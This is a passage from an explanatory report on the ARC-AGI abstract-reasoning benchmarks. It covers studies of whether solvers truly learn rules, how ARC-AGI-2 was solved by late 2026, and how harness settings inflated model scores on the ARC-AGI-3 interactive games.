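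The gap between o3 and people is less certain than the table suggests. The researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct grids. In the unlikely case that all of these were unintended, people's share of unintended rules would rise to 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also saw pictures while the models read digits, and nobody has checked whether people given digits would take the same shortcuts. Still, the classification seems reliable. Four researchers who sorted the same 192 rules agreed about 85% of the time on average, and in over 90% of the cases they examined, the model's grid followed from the rule it had stated.

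When the models received pictures, however, grid accuracy understated how often they found the intended rule. o3 got 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. A score based only on exact grids can therefore understate or overstate a model's ability to find rules.

HRM, TRM and VARC can't state a rule, but researchers can test whether they apply one consistently. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 new puzzles, each with three demonstration pairs and ten test inputs. A solver that has found the right rule should get all ten right, whereas a shortcut will probably fail on some. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the language models they tested, solved 63% of the test inputs. It got at least one input right in 93% of the puzzles and all ten in 23%.

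A solver that knows the rule but has a 10% chance of a slip on each grid would get all ten right only 0.9^10 ≈ 35% of the time. Many of the failures may therefore be errors in applying a rule the model had found.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained VARC and TRM from scratch on the demonstration pairs of all 1,600 puzzles. VARC solved 18% of the test inputs but got all ten test inputs right in only 2% of the puzzles, and TRM did so in 0.1%. When VARC received 24 pairs per puzzle instead of three, it got all ten right in 58.3% of the puzzles, more than any of the language models, which had only three pairs. It seems VARC can learn most of these rules but often learns only part of a rule from three pairs.

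This is the best evidence that such networks learn the wrong rule from a few examples, but it isn't a test of the systems that hold the ARC records, because Mondorf and colleagues deliberately left out augmentation, test-time training and voting, which together account for much of the published scores. The embeddings do contain some general information. Puzzles that require the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, had more similar embeddings than puzzles with different operations in 86% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Deliège and colleagues found that ordinary test-time training blurs such patterns.

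### PotARCin and the five uses of a rule

Three members of the same group took the question further in *PotARCin*. They argue that someone who has acquired a skill should be able to use it in more than one way. The name refers to "Potemkin understanding", a term for models that answer test questions about a concept correctly but fail on closely related ones. For each ARC task, the benchmark adds five exercises to the usual one. With the L-shape task as the example, a model has to:

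- write a program that completes the squares (definition);
- look at five pairs of grids and say which of them follow the rule (classification);
- invent a new pair that follows it (constrained generation);
- repair a pair in which something is wrong, such as a notch filled with the wrong colour, without changing too much (editing);
- start from an output and produce an input that would lead to it, in this case by removing the dark-blue cells (inversion).

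Programs check the answers. Every exercise starts in a fresh context, so the model sees the demonstrations again but not its earlier work. The researchers tested five language models, mostly at low reasoning settings, on the 400 public training tasks and on P-ARC, a set of 50 puzzles they wrote. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with a single attempt, averaged over two runs.

| Model | Training tasks: output grid | Training tasks: all five exercises | P-ARC: output grid | P-ARC: all five exercises |
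|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 58 | 45 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 38 | 64 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84 | 47 | 31 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73 | 21 | 24 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63 | 39 | 17 | 2 |

Kimi K2.5 was the worst at producing output grids on the training tasks, but it passed all five exercises nearly twice as often as MiniMax M2.5. The ordinary ARC score evidently misses some differences between models. Scores also fell sharply from the training tasks to the new puzzles, even on output grids. The models may have trained on the public tasks, but P-ARC is probably harder as well, so familiarity probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

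The pass rate falls from one exercise to five partly because each added exercise is another chance to fail. Gemini passed each of the five on 76% to 88% of the training tasks. If the results were independent, it would pass all five on 40% of the tasks, but it did so on 58%. To separate this effect from a real gap in understanding, the researchers took 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything. At least one failure occurred in 25.5% of trials with five different exercises and in 20.2% of trials with one exercise repeated five times. Without constrained generation, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. This is weak evidence that different exercises reveal more failures than repetition does.

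*PotARCin* claims that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but answered another exercise wrongly, the program's output matched that answer only 21% of the time on the training tasks. This is close to what one would expect, because a correct program will almost always disagree with a wrong answer. The result does show that a model that can write the rule as code often fails to apply it elsewhere. Each exercise started afresh, so the model may have worked out a different rule the second time. GPT-5.4's results did vary between runs. It passed all five exercises on 185 tasks in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 tasks were passed in both.

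No one gave the five exercises to a group of ordinary people either. The researchers checked that at least one team member besides the puzzle's author could produce the output grid for each P-ARC puzzle, but this doesn't show how often people would pass all five exercises. More effort would also help the models, since Claude passed all five on 37.6% of the training tasks with a thinking budget and on 21.8% without one. PotARCin is good evidence that a correct grid can come from a fragile grasp of the rule, but it can't yet support the claim that people's grasp is firmer. It also didn't include any system that trains on the test puzzles.

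### What carries over to the next puzzle

The ARChitects' program discards its weight changes after every task, so solving one puzzle doesn't help with the next. *How to Train Your HRM*, a study of training HRM with limited computing, calls the final stage of its procedure per-task "overfitting", because it produces a specialised model for each task. A critic may reasonably doubt that making a temporary, specialised model for each task amounts to general reasoning.

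The reply is that ARC was never meant to test continual learning, which *PotARCin* also distinguishes from skill acquisition. The rules differ from task to task, so a system can carry over little except general familiarity with the puzzles. TRM and Vakde's network do share what they learn across the test tasks, and critics object to that too. The two objections apply to different systems, so a developer who avoids one will tend to face the other.

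What a solver learns on ARC may also not carry over to other kinds of problem. ARC Prize only guessed that HRM would not generalise. HRM and TRM also solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes, but only after separate training for each, so those results show that the method transfers but not that the acquired skill does. Vakde similarly takes the fall in large language models' scores from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 as a sign that they had learned to solve ARC puzzles rather than to reason abstractly in general.

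### Disagreements about facts and about the word

Experiments can settle some of these disagreements. The test with one puzzle alone has largely settled how much the other test puzzles contribute. Researchers could run ConceptARC at Scale on the complete versions of VARC and TRM, with augmentation and test-time training, to see whether they still learn partial rules. They could also give PotARCin's exercises to people, and measure whether a network trained on ARC learns an unrelated kind of puzzle faster than an untrained one does.

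Other disagreements would remain even after all of these experiments. Kellogg and ARC Prize described the same HRM results differently, one as memorised answers and the other as a program in the weights. If "reasoning" means getting new cases right after a few examples, VARC reasons, at least on the puzzles it solves, but it doesn't if the word means working with a rule that one can state, check and use in other ways. Vakde doubts that general abstract reasoning exists at all, and suggests that people may be specialised too.

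Chollet defines intelligence as a matter of degree, relative to a range of tasks, which avoids the yes-or-no question of whether these methods count as general reasoning. According to Vakde's summary of Chollet's position, solving ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 implies some fluid intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, but not AGI.

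## How the second version was solved by December 2026

In May 2025 no system had scored more than 3% on the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-2. Contest entries had to run offline on limited hardware, and the best scored 24% in November 2025 and 91.25% in December 2026. Commercial models, which run at whatever price the user will pay, reached 95.8% in November 2026. Because these limits differ so much, a single ranking of the scores would be misleading.

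### NVARC and the 2025 contest

The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams. Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA who competed as NVARC, won it with 24.03% on the private set, or about 29 of the 120 tasks. The grand prize required solving 102. Their entry cost about $0.20 a task to run.

The contest's 12-hour limit left three minutes for each task. According to NVIDIA, language models that reason at length, use tools or work as agents were too slow for this limit. Sorokin and Puget therefore did the slow reasoning before the contest and used it to make practice puzzles:

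1. Open-weight language models split puzzle ideas into simpler concepts and wrote new puzzles in stages. The data that NVARC published include 103,000 of these synthetic puzzles and a larger collection of 3.2 million augmented ones.
2. Sorokin and Puget fine-tuned Qwen3 4B, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Alibaba with four billion weights.
3. For each contest task, the program trained the model further on that task's demonstration pairs, as the ARChitects' program had done in 2024.
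4. They also trained versions of TRM, the small looping network, as another component of the entry.

Generating tasks in bulk was becoming common. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a solver despite its title, argues that the 1,120 public tasks are too few to train a large model and reports generating 2.3 million more.

The $0.20 leaves out the cost of writing the puzzles and fine-tuning the model on them. NVIDIA says that after this preparation the final models "only needed to recognize and adapt patterns". The 24%, like the scores of other heavily practised models, therefore doesn't measure only learning from a few examples. CompressARC, which had no practice, scored about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. NVIDIA doesn't give a score for its model without test-time training, so it's unclear how much of the 24% came from the weight updates.

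The ARChitects finished second with 16.53%. They spent the first half of the contest improving their 2024 system, then switched to a masked diffusion model, which starts with all the output cells hidden and can fill them in any order instead of starting at the top left. Their model also took its own answers as input and revised them.

Scores on the running leaderboard, which used the semi-private tasks, were probably a little higher than the final ones. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, lists NVARC at 27.64%, and ARC Prize gives MindsAI 15.42% in one place and 12.64% in the final ranking. The 27.64% and 15.42% figures probably come from the running leaderboard. Several of the 2026 scores also come from a running leaderboard, so the corresponding final scores may be about three points lower.

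### A refinement loop on the L-shape task

*ARC Prize 2025* describes the refinement loop as the theme of that year. Such a loop uses feedback about what went wrong to turn one version of a program into a slightly better one. The term covers systems that revise code, language models whose chain of thought another model checks, and test-time training, where the "program" is the network's weights. Nearly every successful ARC solver since 2024 fits this definition, so the term explains little unless we also know what a system revises and where its feedback comes from.

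Loops that revise code are the easiest to follow. In an example from *Do LLMs have fluid intelligence?*, a model writes a Python function and runs it on the first demonstration input, but the output doesn't match the correct grid. The model then tries a rule involving gravity and writes a new function, which passes the check.

On the L-shape task from the start of this report, one cycle might run like this:

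```
Program 1   Find the two-by-two block around each L.
            If its top-right cell is empty, paint it dark blue.
  Pair 1    1 cell missing:  row 5, column 5
  Pair 2    2 cells missing: row 2, column 5 and row 6, column 4

Program 2   Find the two-by-two block around each L.
            Paint whichever cell is empty dark blue.
  Pair 1    correct
  Pair 2    correct
```

Program 1 is based only on the upper L in the first pair. From the list of missing cells, the model can see that the program handles some L-shapes and skips others, which is much more useful than learning only that the answer is wrong. Program 2 fits both pairs, so the software runs it on the test input, where it fills all four notches correctly. As in any program search, a wrong rule that happened to fit both pairs would also have passed.

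Two loops of this kind held the best ARC-AGI-2 scores for part of 2025. Berman, who had evolved Python functions in 2024, now had the model write its rules in English. English can express rules that are awkward to code, but a computer can't run them directly, so a language model has to apply them to each demonstration input before the software can compare the grids. Eric Pang kept Python and let his system build up a library of useful functions. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports ARC-AGI-2 scores of 29.4% for Berman's method, with xAI's Grok 4 as the model, and 26.0% for Pang's. Both scores are higher than NVARC's, but neither system had to run offline.

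### Training on failed programs

A loop like the one above normally leaves the language model unchanged. SOAR, by Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, has a language model search for programs and then fine-tunes the model on the record of that search, so that it searches better the next time. It won second place in the 2025 paper awards. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, SOAR needs no hand-written solutions or purpose-built programming language. It raised the scores of open models on ARC-AGI-1 to as much as 52%.

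Most programs in such a search are wrong, but the model can still learn from them through hindsight relabelling, which Barbadillo (2025) used in *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge*. Program 1 above fails the L-shape task but solves a different puzzle, in which only L-shapes with the notch at the top right get filled. The software replaces the correct outputs with the ones Program 1 produced, and the model trains on this new puzzle with Program 1 as its solution. Any program that runs without an error can become a valid training example in this way.

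Barbadillo did this during the test, alternating between search and training on each task. This beat searching with fixed weights for the same number of attempts. But the system solved none of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so his fifth place in the contest, with 6.53%, must have come from another method. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis reports that two people spent about three months extending SOAR to ARC-AGI-2 and scored only 1.67% on the semi-private set, which is two tasks. Learning from failed programs evidently wasn't enough when the model couldn't get close to the right program to begin with.

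### Commercial models, from 31% to 95.8%

Commercial models had far stronger starting points. The table follows them through the year after the 2025 contest. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task, and the table gives costs where the sources include them. The figures for December 2025 come from ARC Prize, IntuitionLabs and TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). Those for February 2026 come from Imbue (2026), an AI company that built its own refinement loop. The last score is ARC Prize's, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

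| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77.16 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's loop | 54% | $30.57 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | not given |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash in Imbue's loop | 61.4% | $2.42 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | not given |
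| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro in Imbue's loop | 95.1% | $8.71 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | not given |

Poetiq is a startup whose software asks a model for a solution, collects feedback on it, has the model analyse the feedback and asks for a better one. This loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points and its cost about 38-fold. Google's Deep Think mode, in which Gemini reasons for much longer, scored nine points less than the loop and cost two and a half times as much. Some of that reasoning is wasted. On one ARC-AGI-1 task that both Gemini 3 Pro and Deep Think solved, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Deep Think used 138,000.

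Loops kept helping as the models improved. Poetiq's loop removed a third of Gemini 3 Pro's failures. Imbue's removed about 42% of the failures of Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 34.0% without it, and 59% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. But the biggest gains came from better models. Gemini 3.1 Pro without a loop solved far more tasks in February than any system with one had solved in December, and the price of scoring above 54% fell from about $31 a task to $2.42 over the same period.

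By then the best systems had also passed the average person's score of 60%, but not necessarily a good solver's. ARC Prize has no score for a good solver on these tasks, and its evidence is thin even for the older set. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that nothing is known about the two people who tested the older set's private tasks, and that they were probably not typical.

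### The colour code

While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed a line in the model's reasoning that began "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6)". In the usual display of ARC puzzles, 3 is green and 6 is magenta. But ARC Prize had sent the model only grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours. The colour code is arbitrary, so the model couldn't have worked it out from the puzzle. It must have recognised the format and recalled the code from its training data.

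The organisers concluded that ARC material is well represented in the model. This is convincing, since the number code for colours appears in years of public programs, papers and discussions of the benchmark. But their conclusion doesn't show that the material helped the model solve anything, because knowing that 3 means green is no help with a rule about notches. Their reasoning also can't show whether the model practised on the puzzles, which is what matters. Chollet, Knoop and their co-authors believe that this kind of knowledge does help, but say they can't tell how much, or whether the companies trained on ARC deliberately. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* is less cautious and states that laboratories now tune their systems to ARC's specific logic.

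A hidden test set stops a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still practise on thousands of puzzles of the same kind, as NVARC did openly. If the public and hidden tasks are similar enough, a system can overfit to the whole family of puzzles without seeing a hidden one. The organisers had made this easier by matching the three evaluation sets for difficulty, which also made the public tasks better practice for the private ones.

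New puzzles are the best check on this kind of overfitting, but scores on the new puzzles in *PotARCin* may be lower only because those puzzles were harder. There is also a risk that the semi-private tasks leaked when the organisers sent them to companies' models, which could inflate commercial scores.

### The results of 4 December 2026

ARC Prize announced in advance that 2026 would be the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 contest. The target was still 85% on the private set, and under the rules the grand prize would go to the top score this time. The organisers released the results on 4 December, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85%. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second.

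A score of 91.25% equals 109.5 of the 120 tasks. The half presumably comes from a task with two test inputs, of which the program solved one. A leak can't explain the score of Chen's program, which ran offline on tasks that no company had received. Its score also makes a leak a less likely explanation for the commercial scores, which it nearly matched. Practice on similar puzzles could still have helped both Chen's program and the commercial systems.

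Faisal does not describe how Chen's program worked. He credits the year's overall progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", which could mean weight updates, program search or notes. The winning entries are open source, so other researchers can check how much Chen's score depends on training during the test.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another high-scoring entry in more detail. It scored 87.22% on the running leaderboard. That is above the 85% line, but a drop like NVARC's between the leaderboard and the private set would have put it just below. For each task:

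1. Several agents, which are copies of a language model that can run code, work independently in separate folders. Each writes programs that turn inputs into outputs and tests them.
2. Another agent, the refiner, inspects their solutions and revises the candidate grids.

This is the approach that had failed for Trelis and that NVIDIA had considered too slow for the contest. Frieder made it fit by squeezing a much larger model onto the contest's hardware. The model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 176 billion weights, 44 times as many as NVARC's. At the usual 16 bits per weight these would take up 352 gigabytes, and the four L4 graphics processors that the contest allowed have 96 between them. At three bits per weight the total is

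> 176 billion × 3 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 66 gigabytes

which leaves some room for the agents' work. (This is a rough figure, because Frieder reduced only part of the network to three bits.) The model is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many blocks, of which it uses only a few for each token. Frieder removed some of the blocks, stored the others at low precision and retrained the model to make up for the lost accuracy. He also trained a small model to guess the next few tokens so that the large one only had to check them, which sped up the agents' work.

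In this pipeline, the agents adapt to a task by writing and testing programs. Frieder describes no weight updates on the test tasks, though one of his two selected entries used weights he had improved by reinforcement learning before the test. If his account is complete, test-time training is no longer necessary for a score in the high eighties, although the winning entries of 2024 and 2025 relied on it.

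Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result. That may be true of the last few points, but the contrast with 2025 suggests that the quality of the model writing the programs mattered most, since the method of proposing, running and correcting programs was also available to Barbadillo and Trelis. Running Frieder's software with a 2025 model would settle the question.

### Smaller systems

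The other offline systems with published scores are far smaller and did much worse. The scores come from different task sets, so gaps of a few points in this table don't mean much.

| System | What it adapts during the test | Score | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen's winning entry | not described | 91.25% | Private |
| Frieder's agents | Programs | 87.22% | Running leaderboard |
| 76-million-weight network | not described | 35.69% | Running leaderboard |
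| AlexNot combined with NVARC | Programs and weights | 31.53% | Running leaderboard |
| NVARC, 2025 | Weights | 24.03% | Private |
| AlexNot alone | Programs | 13.33% | Public evaluation |

Faisal mentions the 76-million-weight network only briefly, as a model trained from scratch. It has about a fiftieth as many weights as NVARC's language model, yet it beat NVARC's leaderboard score by eight points. It also did much better than earlier networks that started from random weights, such as TRM, which scored 6.2% in ARC Prize's run, and Vakde's network in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, which scored 7% on the public tasks. "From scratch" means that the network didn't start as a language model. Its training may still have included many artificial puzzles, as TraceViT's did before it scored 24.3%, so the 76-million-weight network's score can't be taken as a measure of learning from few examples.

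*ARCANA* (2026) provides a rare measurement of what weight updates contribute on these tasks. Its system has 48 million weights and scored 32.5% under the 2026 contest's limits. Removing the test-time training of a small LoRA add-on lowered the score by 7.5%, and removing only one other component lowered it more. If those are percentage points, the updates supplied nearly a quarter of the score. However, the paper wrongly describes NVARC as built on LongT5, the model MindsAI used, so its comparisons with other systems need checking.

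AlexNot uses no neural network. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built it to find out how far a solver could get without deep learning. It looks for the program that best compresses a task's grids, counting both the program's length and its errors. CompressARC pursues a similar goal by adjusting a network's weights. AlexNot instead changes promising programs, keeps the better ones and repeats. Hand-written pattern detectors based on core knowledge suggest which changes to try. People can read every program it finds.

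AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public evaluation tasks, using 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and $0.000035 per task, less than 1/5,000 of NVARC's cost. Icecuber had scored 1.6% on the semi-private set, so this is an advance for search without learning. But Case and Danger compare this public score with the private scores of 2025, and developers can study the public tasks while they build a system.

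Their test on the Kaggle leaderboard avoids that problem. AlexNot needed less than five minutes for all 240 hidden tasks, which left nearly all of the 12 hours for NVARC's program. Together they scored 31.53%, about four points more than NVARC's probable leaderboard score. If AlexNot had solved 13% of the hidden tasks and NVARC had solved none of those, the gain would have been 13 points. Either NVARC already solved most of the tasks that AlexNot could, or AlexNot does worse on hidden tasks than on public ones.

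## Interactive games in 2026 and scores that depend on the software around the model

The organisers had lost confidence in grid puzzles well before the last ARC-AGI-2 contest ended, because models could practise on endless puzzles of the same kind. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a model repeatedly writing new puzzles, solving them, and training on the solutions that pass a check, until it hardly needs to adapt during the test.

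On 25 March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) launched a replacement made of 135 small video games without instructions. Of these, 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 private, whereas ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public tasks for every private one. The organisers had matched ARC-AGI-2's evaluation sets for difficulty, but they made the new hidden games harder than the public ones and based them on largely different ideas, so that practice on the public games would help less.

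### How a game works

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action per turn. Depending on the game, the actions are some combination of five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough for players to learn the controls. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they don't use conventions such as green meaning "go". They require the same core knowledge as the 2019 puzzles, plus some everyday physics, such as gravity and bouncing.

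Each game has only a four-character code, because a name might give away its aim. In the public game cd82, which ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* discusses, the screen shows a container and, at the top left, a target pattern. To win, a player has to:

1. try the keys, and find that one rotates the container and another dips it in paint;
2. work out that the container's orientation decides which side gets the colour;
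3. guess that the aim is to reproduce the pattern at the top left;
4. plan which way to turn the container before each dip.

ARC Prize calls these four abilities exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. A grid puzzle mainly tests modelling, since the demonstration pairs are supplied and the aim is always to produce the output grid. In cd82 the player has to gather the evidence, and each action used to gather it can lower the score.

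### Scoring one level

On each level, ARC Prize compares the system's actions with a human baseline:

> level score = (baseline actions ÷ system's actions)²

ARC Prize sets the baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by people who were new to the game and completed the level. A model can think for any length of time between moves without adding to its action count, but restarting a level counts as an action, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out.

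Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level of the public game ka59 in 37 actions. ARC Prize's analysis doesn't give the baseline, but the score it reports for the game fits a baseline of about 28 actions. That gives

> (28 ÷ 37)² ≈ 0.57

or 57% for the level. If Opus had taken twice as many actions, it would have earned a quarter of that, about 14%. Later levels count for more. In a seven-level game like ka59 the weights run from 1 to 7 and add up to 28 (the same number as the baseline, by coincidence), so the first level is worth 1/28 of the game. Opus completed no other level, so it scored 57% ÷ 28, or about 2%, for the whole game.

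A system that beats the baseline can score up to 115% on a level, which can make up for a slower level. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* would allow 132%, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 115%. A system that fails to finish a game can score at most the weighted share of the levels it completed. ARC Prize also stops a model that has used five times the baseline on a level, so a completed level scores at least (1/5)² = 4%.

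Chollet's 2019 formula divides by experience. The grid puzzles were only meant to hold experience constant, but the games measure it by counting each action as one unit. Like the 2019 formula, the games' score doesn't account for how much computing a system uses.

### People and the first models

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. Each session lasted 90 minutes, and half of all attempts took less than 7.4 minutes. About ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it.

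The launch announcement reads "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." As with ARC-AGI-2, the 100% follows from the selection rule and means only that each game has been beaten by at least one person. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 plays of the 25 public games, and players finished the game in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, eight of eleven finished the game cd82, and only two of fourteen finished another. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

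The forum post *momom2's Shortform* called the comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that the organisers had chosen a measure that would give the result they wanted. The baseline counts only people who succeeded, and squaring lowers the score of anyone slower. The baseline was even stricter at launch, when it used the second-best player. ARC Prize soon switched to the median, partly because one player's lucky early choice could set a baseline that others couldn't match, and scores for people and machines rose by about half a point.

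The objection to the 100% is fair, but the squaring can't explain why the models scored so low. A model that finished every level at the slowest permitted pace would have scored 4%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.37% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for Grok 4.20. ARC Prize's April paper gives slightly different figures, with Opus 4.6 highest at 0.50%. Both sets of scores are well below 4%, so the models must have failed to finish most levels.

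Part of the difficulty may have been reading the grids. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that imitate the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, with short strings in place of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five text games. Some of the original puzzles are spatial, so the text versions are only approximate, and the result can't show how much of the difficulty came from perception and how much from spatial reasoning.

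### Three recurring errors

ARC Prize then studied 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. The staff wrote a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They found three recurring errors.

The most common failure was to notice what an action did without seeing how it could help. In the game cd82, Opus had found the key that rotates the container by step four and had seen another key apply paint by step six. It never combined the two into a plan to copy the target, and it scored zero.

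The models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a game about falling sand or flooding areas with colour, and took another game, about key combinations, for the arcade game Breakout. It then wasted actions testing rules from the wrong game.

The third error was winning a level with a wrong idea of how the game worked. In ka59, Opus believed that a click teleported its character, and the first level was easy enough to win despite this mistake. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to fill them and never recovered.

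Opus tended to fail by settling on a wrong theory and acting on it, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea and then moved on to others. In a game with mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but went on to consider Tetris, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

ARC Prize doesn't say how often each error occurred. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the official runs, so the analysis relies on separate runs that prompted it to describe its thinking. More importantly, the errors may not have come from the models alone, because a player that forgets its reasoning after each move will also have trouble turning observations into a plan or carrying a lesson into the next level.

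### What GPT-5.6 Sol could not remember

A model plays through a harness, the software that sends it each grid, stores its notes and passes its moves to the game. ARC Prize deliberately keeps its standard harness simple. The model gets the grid as text and a short prompt stating that it is playing a game and should try to win. It has no tools and can carry forward only what it writes in its replies. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with this harness in early July 2026, a record at the time. On 24 July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

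Five days later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of Sol's confusion to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, a grid takes up 4,096 characters, so only about 42 grids fit. A person needs about 50 actions to finish the sixth level of one public game, so for a model that needed as many actions, the harness would have dropped the first moves before the level ended.

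OpenAI changed both settings. It kept Sol's private reasoning from turn to turn, and it used compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting off the start as the standard harness does. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol wrote about a sixth as much text. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. OpenAI gives no separate scores for the two settings.

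The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% on the easier public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones. If Sol's semi-private score of 7.8% had risen in the same proportion as its public score, it would have reached about 22%, still behind Opus 5.

In reply, Chollet ruled out any harness that was built to solve the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that are available to all of a company's customers and weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies raises a parity problem, but thought this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost.

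### One model, two scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. In the second harness, the provider adapter, the maker's own software preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs for the semi-private games (costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars):

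| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

More reasoning helped a great deal on the standard harness, where the model had to reconstruct its understanding from its notes on every turn. It also lowered the cost, because the model needed fewer actions. With the adapter, more reasoning made almost no difference. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that Astra still scored 96.7% on the adapter with reasoning switched off. That run should have had little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain probably came from the better record of the game's history.

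Constantin's title goes too far, though, because the harness and the model both mattered. Sol had many of the same advantages in OpenAI's July test and still scored only 38.3% on the easier games. On the standard harness alone, the best OpenAI score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months.

Later models showed a similar gap. The figures below are from Faisal, except Claude Fable 5.2's adapter score, which is from ARC Prize's *Results*.

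| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Fable 5.2's 81.2% on the standard harness comes from Faisal's news report. ARC Prize lists only one score for the model, 97.72%, and doesn't name the harness. That is almost certainly the adapter score, since the same column lists 100.00% for GPT-6.2 and 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon. On Faisal's figures, Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points on the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher with the adapters.

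Comparing scores from the two harnesses exaggerates progress. Constantin says a comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including on The Next Web, the site she writes for. The organisers' own results page makes the same mistake easy, because it lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in a single column.

### Notes as a form of learning

Keeping notes is also test-time adaptation, but it stores what the model has learned as text instead of changing the weights. After twenty moves in cd82, the model's context (all the text it can currently read) might include notes that one key rotates the container and another applies paint. With these notes, the model will choose a different move than it would without them.

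The ARChitects' program discarded its weight changes after each puzzle, which did no harm because the next puzzle had a new rule. The standard harness, however, discarded Sol's reasoning after each move within the same game, which is closer to resetting a network after every training step, except that Sol kept its short notes.

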